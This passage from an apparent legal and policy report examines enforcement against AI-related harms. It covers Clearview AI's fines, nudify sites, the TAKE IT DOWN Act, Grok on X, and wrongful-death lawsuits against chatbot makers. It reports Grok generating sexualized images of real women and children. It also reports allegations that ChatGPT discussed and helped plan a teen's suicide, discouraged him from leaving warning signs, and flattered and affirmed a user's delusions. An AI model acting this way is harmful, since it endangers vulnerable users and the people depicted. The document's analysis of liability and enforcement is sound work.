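The office probably had other priorities until the plaintiffs in Illinois showed what such a claim was worth. A shortage of money doesn't explain the long delay well, because one successful case could have paid for the litigation many times over. The Justice Department was similarly selective about robocall fines. When only one office can enforce a law, enforcement depends on that office's interest, and a new attorney general can revive it or leave the law unused.

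Texas also sued too late to have caused Facebook to drop the feature, which the company had shut down the year before. The settlement may still deter other companies, and George and Newman (2024), lawyers who advise businesses, see it as a sign of more privacy enforcement to come. Texas did avoid one of Illinois's problems, multimillion-dollar claims against small employers over fingerprint clocks, because its attorney general had no reason to spend time on them.

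Private suits therefore came years earlier and reached many more companies, but the attorney general obtained just as much per resident once he acted. That conclusion rests on two states and one shared defendant, and it does not show whether Illinois residents are better protected than Texans. The study of old aircraft could compare accident rates before and after a change in the law, but the settlements in Illinois and Texas include no count of harms, such as thieves misusing a stolen fingerprint or police arresting the wrong person after a face search.

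### Clearview's unpaid European fines

Clearview, founded in 2017, uses software to copy photographs of people from public websites, including social media, and convert each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back photographs of that person from the database, with links to the pages where they appeared. The database held about 3 billion images in early 2020, when The New York Times exposed the business, and about 10 billion by October 2021.

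The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Britain kept a nearly identical rule after leaving. Regulators in five countries used these rules to fine Clearview:

| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
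| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with further penalties for not complying |

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon, found that Clearview had paid nothing toward its European fines and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. If Clearview keeps no assets in Europe, regulators there have nothing to seize, and a €200 million fine would deter it no more than a €20 million one.

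Greece and Italy had trouble even delivering the papers to the company. Greece sent its decision through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, where officials noted in September 2024 that nobody from the company had collected it. Italy also tried its consulate, got no reply, and was advised to hire an American law firm. No treaty provides for American courts to collect these fines, and those courts do not normally enforce another government's administrative penalties.

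An official at the Greek regulator told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment," and described the maximum fine as a way to name and shame the company. Shaming may work on a firm that wants European customers, but Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, responded to the Dutch fine by saying the company had no customers in the EU and did nothing there that would make it subject to the GDPR. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes him calling the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable".

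Clearview has also argued that it cannot obey. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company cannot delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. This is a fair objection to deleting everyone in a country at once, but Clearview can delete individuals who ask when it has a legal reason to, as it does through opt-out programmes for residents of several American states.

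Regulators have had more success with companies that have offices in the EU, such as Google, Amazon and Meta. When a company has none, they have turned to people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organizations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, much as brand owners went after spam shops through their banks. This can keep Dutch organizations from using the product, but it does not stop the company from collecting images of Dutch people's faces for customers elsewhere.

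The Dutch regulator has also investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could lead to jail time for executives, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The threat of arrest might matter to an executive who wants to travel to Europe, even though a fine on the company does not.

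### Four years of argument over jurisdiction

Clearview did contest the British fine. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, had also served it with an enforcement notice. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company has argued that an order to delete data could end its business. That risk would give it a much stronger reason to fight than the £7.5 million fine.

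In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the notice. An appeal tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back for a ruling on whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026.

The Court of Appeal has three questions before it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour, or only supply a search tool? If only its customers do the monitoring, is its own work closely enough related to theirs for the law to apply? Does that work fall outside British law because the customers are foreign police and security agencies? The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side, argues that only governments can claim such protection, not a private company that sells to them.

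If the ICO wins, a company outside the UK will find it harder to escape British privacy law by selling only to foreign governments. But more than four years after the fine, judges were still deciding whether the regulator could act. Even a final victory would not by itself get the fine paid, because Clearview's assets would still be in the United States.

### Clearview in American courts

American plaintiffs moved much faster, filing the first federal suit on January 22, 2020, four days after the New York Times article appeared online. Eleven suits eventually came before one federal judge in Illinois. They included claims under the Illinois Act, weaker claims under California, New York and Virginia law, and a still weaker claim for everyone else in the country.

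These plaintiffs could find Clearview and take it to court, but it could not pay them. If a million Illinois residents in the database each won the minimum $1,000, the company would owe $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million. Other creditors had first claim on its assets, so the victims would have received little in bankruptcy. A retired judge who mediated the case reported that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars.

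The lawyers therefore negotiated for a share of the company. The victims would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview listed its shares or its owners sold it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the victims' claim to an investor, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* and valued the stake at $51.75 million.

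The lawyers would have taken 39.1% of this, or about $20 million, leaving about $31.5 million. Clearview did not know the names of the people in its database, so the settlement's administrator had to look for them through advertisements. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, less than one for every thousand American adults. The average payment would have been between $250 and $485.

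Few claimants would have received the average payment, because the deal gave ten shares to each claimant from Illinois, five to each from California, New York or Virginia, and one to each from elsewhere. If 100,000 people had claimed, with a quarter from Illinois, a quarter from the other three states and half from the rest of the country, an Illinois resident would have received about $740 and a Texan about $74. Texas also had a law protecting people's face data, but it gave them no right to sue.

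Critics objected that the victims would profit from the growth of the business that had wronged them. Public Citizen, which represented two of them, argued that the deal in effect required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed it. All eight original class representatives had refused to agree, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who agreed.

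In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set the settlement aside because everyone who approved the ten-to-one split came from a state that benefited from it. The court accepted in principle that victims could be paid with a stake in the company, since the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy. The judges also called the replacement of all eight representatives a possible "red flag", and told the lower court to consider it if the lawyers propose another deal. After six years of litigation, the class has so far received no money.

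A different suit changed what Clearview does. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under the Illinois Act in May 2020, asking for an injunction instead of damages. In the settlement two years later, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private companies access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois Act, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers had included shops trying to identify people on security cameras, but since the settlement it has served only government agencies and their contractors.

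Clearview's inability to pay did not matter in that case, because stopping sales to shops costs little. Greece and France had also ordered the company to change its conduct, but an American court can punish a New York company that disobeys. The injunction did not remove the database or end police use of it, so Clearview can still collect the faces of people in Illinois and Europe who have never heard of it.

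## Sexual deepfakes and the duty to take them down

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. Some companies let customers upload a photograph of someone and get back a fake nude. Since May 2026, US law has required social networks to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A few months before that requirement took effect, the chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of real people in public on X. The company that built Grok also owned X.

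### From a photograph to a fake nude

Suppose a student wants to humiliate a classmate. He saves a holiday photo from her Instagram page and uses a search engine to find a "nudify" site, which uses AI to remove the clothes from pictures of real people. He signs in with his Google account, uploads the photo and pays a dollar. The site runs the photo through an image model, an AI system that generates or edits pictures, and sends back a fake nude. He shares it in a group chat, and somebody copies it to X.

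At least seven businesses played a part: the developer of the image model, the nudify site, the search engine, the sign-in service, the company hosting the site, the payment company and the social network. Only the nudify site exists to make such images.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudification sites in March 2026, with more than 40 million combined monthly visitors. Some charged as little as $1 an image. One claimed to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes commissions of up to 50% and tools that let outsiders set up their own nudification sites.

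The operators are hard to identify. Registration records hid the owners of 144 of the 181 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier sites and found that the same operators often ran several of them. It identified 14 companies, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had registrations in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law.

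The businesses that serve these sites are much easier to find. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181, and Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 and that more than 50 offered Google sign-in. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue saw no sign that the infrastructure companies knew what they were supporting.

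Payment companies have less control over these sites than they had over the spam shops. Some sites show a card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits people to collect customers' money through personal Venmo or Cash App accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Others take Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend in the Telegram messaging app.

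Although social networks help spread the images, they accounted for only 3.6% of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Search engines supplied 25%, and more than half of visitors went directly to the sites. A ban on nudify advertising would therefore miss most of the traffic, though new customers may first see a site in an advertisement and type its address later.

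### Suing the sites and the people who use them

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. This was regulator enforcement, so it did not depend on a victim with the money to sue. By mid-2025 one operator had settled, and several of the sites had closed or blocked visitors from California. But the suit did not shrink the trade as a whole. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) had already counted more than 200 services built on freely available models, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the 181 sites more than a year and a half after the city sued.

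In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind an app called CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta had the advertiser's account records and the money to sue abroad, which few victims have. Yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that had run on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025. Some may have run before the lawsuit, so they do not show that it failed, but they do show how much advertising one lawsuit leaves for Meta's own checks to catch.

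Victims have also sued. Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services, had 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). That month a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Even if she wins, she will have to find assets that an American court can reach.

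The person who ordered the image can be easier to find than a telephone scammer, because he often knows the victim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found forum users asking for fake nudes of girlfriends, former girlfriends, sisters and cousins. One wanted images of a teacher so that she would lose her job. But if he is a teenage classmate of the victim, he may have no money to pay damages, and a judgment against him does not remove copies other people have shared.

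The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) mentions an existing federal right to sue over the disclosure of intimate images. Congress created it in 2022 without mentioning AI-generated fakes, so a victim whose real body isn't in the picture has a less certain claim.

### An experiment with 50 fake nudes on X

A victim who cannot reach the site or the person who used it can still ask the social network to remove the image. Before May 2026, no federal law specifically required the network to do so. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X responded to such requests.

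Researchers used AI to make nude pictures of five invented women and checked with face-search tools that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts on X each posted all five pictures, 50 posts in total. The researchers reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. Each report stated that the person making it had not agreed to the posting.

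X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed no images in the other group during the three weeks of the study, and took no action against that group's accounts.

The comparison was imperfect. The copyright complaints were longer because X had demanded more detail from copyright complainants in a trial run. Only the nudity form required official identification, which may have mattered because the complainants were invented people. The posts averaged about eight views each, so X might have treated a widely shared image differently. But both groups of posts had similarly few views and contained the same five pictures. The gap of 25 removals to none is too large for chance, and legal pressure is the most likely reason for it. A network that ignores a valid copyright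 notice may have to pay damages, while X faced no comparable penalty for ignoring its own nudity rule.

Copyright is still a poor remedy for victims. Whoever took a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have no claim over a picture of herself that a friend took. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be her harasser.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

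Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) in April, and the president signed it on May 19. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which include AI-made fakes. If the person is an adult, the prosecution must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that publication either caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is a minor and the publisher meant to abuse or humiliate them or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if the person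 is a minor.

These crimes do not cover the whole trade. The student in the example commits one when he posts the picture but not when he orders it, and the nudify site that only sends him the picture may not have published anything. The law also requires that a forgery be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* found that fake nudes often carry a watermark or an "AI-generated" label, so a defendant could argue that nobody would have mistaken the picture for a real one.

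The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Internet access providers and email are exempt. The victim, or someone acting for her, must send a signed request that identifies the image, explains that she did not consent and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

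The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty as it would one of its own consumer protection rules. The Act gives victims no private right of action, though some summaries say it does. A victim can receive restitution if a court convicts the person who published the image. If a platform ignores her request, the Act lets her complain to the FTC, but she then depends on the agency to pursue her case, much as Texans had to wait for their attorney general to use the state's face-data law.

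### Letters from the FTC and seizures by prosecutors

In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). It began enforcement on May 19 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). A day later, it warned 12 nudify sites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026).

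The threat of penalties matters to a company like Meta or X, which could owe about $53 million if it ignored 1,000 valid requests. It matters much less to a nudify site with a hidden owner and its money in cryptocurrency. In its model letter, the FTC (2026) also accuses the sites of failing to offer a way to request removal, not of making the images. A site could add a complaints form, comply with the removal duty and keep selling fake nudes. If it sends each image only to the customer who ordered it, victims may find nothing on the site.

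In September 2026 the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. By then the agency's only known actions under the removal duty were letters, which is not surprising four months after the duty began.

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June US authorities seized two domains belonging to CFake, the first such seizure under the Act. French investigators had found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site. Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France under an international convention on cybercrime. French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice.

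In October prosecutors seized two more domains, this time from a site selling stolen intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and French police arrested another suspected administrator. The Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes hacked pictures of real young women and girls, not AI fakes.

No treaty helped European regulators collect their fines from Clearview, but police in several countries have agreed to help each other with cybercrime. That help depends on the suspect living in a country that cooperates and treats the conduct as a crime.

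The effect on the amount of material is less encouraging. MrDeepFakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, about a week after it became clear that the Act would pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography. People shared and requested more deepfakes on all three forums after these events, and in some cases new contributors joined.

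Some of the increase probably came from MrDeepFakes users moving to other sites, so the total across all sites may not have grown. The study also cannot separate the effects of the closure from those of the new law, and it covers the period around the Act's passage, a year before the removal duty began. It does show that these communities persisted despite the prospect of two years in prison and the loss of a major site.

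### Removing too much, and leaving the work to victims

The Act gives a platform more reason to remove an image than to keep it. Suppose somebody asks a platform to take down a news photograph of a topless protest, claiming that it is a non-consensual intimate image. The platform is 95% sure that the picture is lawful. If it refuses and is wrong, it could face a penalty of $53,088, so refusing has an expected cost of up to $2,654. If it removes the picture in good faith because the claim appeared to be true, the Act protects it from being sued over the removal.

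That calculation overstates the risk of a single refusal, because the FTC can act only when a platform fails to "reasonably comply". But the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Act to lead platforms to remove too much, and thinks opponents may challenge it on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Unlike the copyright system, the Act gives the person who posted an image no way to contest its removal and sets no penalty for knowingly false complaints. Congress could add both safeguards without weakening the 48-hour deadline, as long as platforms did not give the victim's name and address to the person who posted the image.

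Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that fast mandatory removal "risks creating collateral damage". She also objected that victims still have to search for the images, report them and start again whenever a copy appears on another site. The student's classmate would have to do this while the pictures were circulating at her school. Some platforms add more steps. When the duty took effect, Bluesky accepted deepfake reports only from logged-in users, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, so a victim without an account would first have to create one.

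### Grok and X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which also took over X. People on X can mention Grok in a reply, and it answers publicly. In December 2025 xAI introduced image editing. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to undress the women or put them in transparent bikinis, and Grok posted the results in the same conversation.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came between late December and January 11. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualized images of real people within weeks, including some of children.

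Most of the usual obstacles to enforcement were missing. The company behind the images was known and had an American address. It controlled the model, so it could refuse a request, and it controlled the network, so it could delete the result and close the user's account. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a fake nude used to mean finding a tool, uploading a picture, generating the image privately and posting it somewhere else. Grok did all of this in one step.

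On January 9 xAI limited image editing to paying users, and on January 14 it added safeguards against undressing people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok for a time, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, on January 26, too late to have caused either change. Nobody outside xAI can tell which of the other pressures mattered most.

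Two studies disagree about whether the changes worked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought Grok appeared to have stopped producing the requested images, though people posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March. Fontana and colleagues examined the images themselves. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, and Grok had made an image in about 50,000 of them. They used an AI model and human reviewers to find sexualized images of real people, and estimated that about 3% of the 50,000 conversations, or roughly 1,500, contained one.

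This study's result is more convincing because it rests on a large sample of what Grok produced and the rate never fell to zero during the five weeks. But its definition is broad. It includes people in sexualized outfits as well as nudes, and users asked for more revealing clothing more often than for nudity. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The study ends in March and has no comparable measurement from early January, so it cannot show how much the safeguards reduced the abuse.

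Since May, X has also had to obey the 48-hour rule, but many of these images fall outside it. The Act uses the 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity and sexual acts. If Grok alters a photo to show a woman in a bikini, she would have no right under the Act to have it removed, however humiliating it is.

The courts may settle who pays. The technology blog Techdirt reported in July 2026 that many people were suing xAI over the images, and that xAI had sued a user over child sexual abuse material made with Grok. One of the suits against xAI had expanded to include Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Police had also arrested people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Section 230 protects websites that only host users' posts, but it may not protect xAI in the same way, because Grok made the images.

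### A duty to stop the images from being made

A removal duty begins only when the victim finds the image and sends a request. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. If somebody posts a fake on Monday evening and the woman in it finds and reports it on Tuesday evening, the network can wait until Thursday evening, and by then most of the people who will ever see it may already have seen it. Removal still matters, since a picture that stays up for years can reach a future employer. But each site has to remove the image separately, and a cropped or edited copy may need its own request.

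A developer that refuses to make the image spares the victim all of this, but it will also refuse some lawful edits. Suppose that 3 of every 100 requests for an image are abusive, about the rate of abusive results that Fontana and colleagues found. A filter that blocks 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 2.7 abusive images and 1.9 harmless ones per 100 requests. The harmless user loses a few minutes or goes to another editor, while the victim of a fake nude can lose a job, so the filter would be worth having even at a much higher error rate.

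Legislators have started to impose such duties, though a broad ban can be hard to defend. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt, which strongly criticizes both Musk and nudify apps, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and agreed that it probably violates the First Amendment. A law that punished companies for knowingly offering nudification, or for failing to use reasonable filters, would be easier to defend than one that could apply to any image editor that someone misuses.

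Neither kind of law can do much about open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Developers can still be required to take precautions before release, such as keeping nude pictures out of the training data and testing what the model will produce. But users can put back much of what the developer left out. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, they can teach a model to reproduce a particular person's face or body from a few photographs.

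Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers studied closely, 96% targeted women. People without the skill to train such a model can pay someone else to do it. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, and some sellers would train a custom model.

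Most of the 35,000 models were on one site, Civitai, which appears to prohibit this use in its terms but did not enforce them well. Many millions of people visit nudify sites, and they seem to prefer a service that does the work for them. A duty on businesses that operate between the open model and the user could therefore prevent much of the harm, though a determined person with a good computer would get around the duty.

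In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores with common search terms. By June the same searches no longer found them, which suggests that both companies had acted. Hosts and sign-in providers could act against nudify websites too, but after *Taamneh* and *Cox* a legislature would probably have to require it. The requirement would also have to cover smaller providers, because a nudify site that loses Cloudflare's services can quickly move to another company.

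## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

If private lawsuits can work against any AI developer, they should work against the makers of the most popular chatbots. Unlike the makers of nudify sites, these companies are publicly known, and they are based in the United States and have a great deal of money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was worth more than $850 billion by mid-2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against it. Families have been suing these companies over suicides and killings since October 2024.

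### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, friends or partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become romantically attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had made its chatbots seem human without protecting children. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

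Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces its two main arguments. The company compared the suit to earlier ones that blamed music, films and video games for a death, which courts had dismissed because the First Amendment protects speech. It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or intangible content such as ideas.

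Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on May 21, 2025. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. A complaint that the app never checked users' ages concerns a defect, but a complaint about a character's bleak view of life does not. On free speech, she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

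A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling. Some accounts, such as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), made it sound more final than it was.

Conway's decision on Google may matter more to large developers. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and given its maker access to essential computing infrastructure. Conway held that these allegations were enough for a claim against Google as a component maker. A company that helps build its model into someone else's chatbot cannot defend itself as easily as DuPont, which had only sold a standard plastic.

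In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. The settlement presumably benefited the families, but it left later plaintiffs to argue both points again.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

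Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, describes the lawsuit as apparently the first to test whether a general-purpose chatbot can be a consumer product that causes injury.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with their son when his distress was obvious, and helped him plan it. In one exchange that Florida quotes from their complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone might find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

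Seven more people or families sued OpenAI on November 6, 2025. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve such cases together in February 2026, so that one judge could manage the evidence and avoid contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and a bank suing over a killing opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, so the Raines had to wait along with plaintiffs who had sued months after them.

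The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five suicides among the eight cases that prompted the consolidation order. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a ban on children using chatbots would not have covered three of them.

By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question in the cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still disputing it 15 months after the Raines sued. The claims have also spread beyond suicide. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given her a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI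 Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Proving defect and causation

A family that sues for product liability has to show that the chatbot had a defect and that the defect caused the death. Florida's complaint uses three tests for a defective design, and the families rely on similar ones. The tests are whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits, and whether the company could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative.

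The families object to particular features of ChatGPT, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and replies that invite the user to keep talking. OpenAI could change each of these and still sell a chatbot, which helps the families with the third test.

Chat logs can show whether such a feature operated as the plaintiffs claim. Allan Brooks, another plaintiff, came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. A jury can understand these figures without knowing how the model works.

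Causation is harder to prove, because people who die by suicide have often been in distress for several reasons. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 vulnerable users would die in a year if a chatbot did not flatter them, and 14 would die if it did. Flattery would then have caused four of the 14 deaths. A court normally requires proof that the defect more likely than not caused the particular death, but the chance that flattery caused any one of the 14 is only 29%. If all 14 families sued with nothing but these statistics, they should all lose, and the company would pay nothing for the four deaths it caused.

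Chat logs help a family escape this problem because they show what happened to one person. Unlike the pensioner in Ohio, these families have a dated record of almost every word. It can show whether the person had thought of suicide before he began using the chatbot, whether he hesitated, and how the chatbot replied if he did.

The record can also help the defence, since it may show that the user had an earlier illness or ignored advice to call a crisis line. Families may also struggle to get it. After Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, police examined his devices and his family spent three months without information.

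### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service. If that is right, the families lose their product liability claims but can still sue for negligence. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a leading summary of American product liability law excludes services, though many commentators think software should count as a product. The choice of label seems a poor guide to who should bear the loss, because a ChatGPT subscriber gets the same design as millions of others, much as a car buyer does.

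The free speech defence is weaker against claims about a chatbot's design than against claims about what it said, so the families do better when they attack the design. An order to check users' ages or turn off the chatbot's memory would not forbid any particular statement. An order never to discuss suicide would restrict what the chatbot can say, and could stop it from helping a student with an essay on *Hamlet*. But the two kinds of claim overlap, because the design allegedly harmed the children through the words the chatbot produced.

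OpenAI also defends itself by pointing to the user's own choices. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier wrong and the death. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a duty to look after the person or where the wrong caused the person's state of mind. The plaintiffs try to fit the second exception by arguing that ChatGPT fostered dependence and delusions, which is probably easier to argue for a child.

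In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed misuse. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also claimed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. But a company that bans a use in its terms has evidently foreseen it, which weakens the defence. The messages directing Adam to seek help support OpenAI's claim that it tried to help him, but they also suggest that its system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation anyway.

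The moral hazard found among aircraft owners probably does not arise here. Parents are very unlikely to watch a child less carefully because they might win damages for the child's death.

### When a chatbot user harms someone else

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had answered the gunman's questions about his weapon, when the student union was busiest, and how much publicity a shooting would get.

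OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Gun manufacturers have used a similar defence with some success. A victim's family has one advantage over the Raines, since the victim did not accept OpenAI's terms or choose to talk to ChatGPT, but the family has to show that OpenAI is responsible for another adult's crime.

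The bank that opposed joining the San Francisco cases represents the estate of an 83-year-old woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. He suspected her of poisoning him, and Florida quotes ChatGPT as assuring him he was not crazy. The claim resembles those in the suicide cases more than those over the Florida State shooting, because the plaintiffs blame the chatbot for strengthening the delusion behind the killing, not just for answering questions.

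A third kind of case depends on what the developer knew. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over a man who was allegedly stalking her with ChatGPT's help. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, begins with negligent entrustment, the claim a victim can bring against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months.

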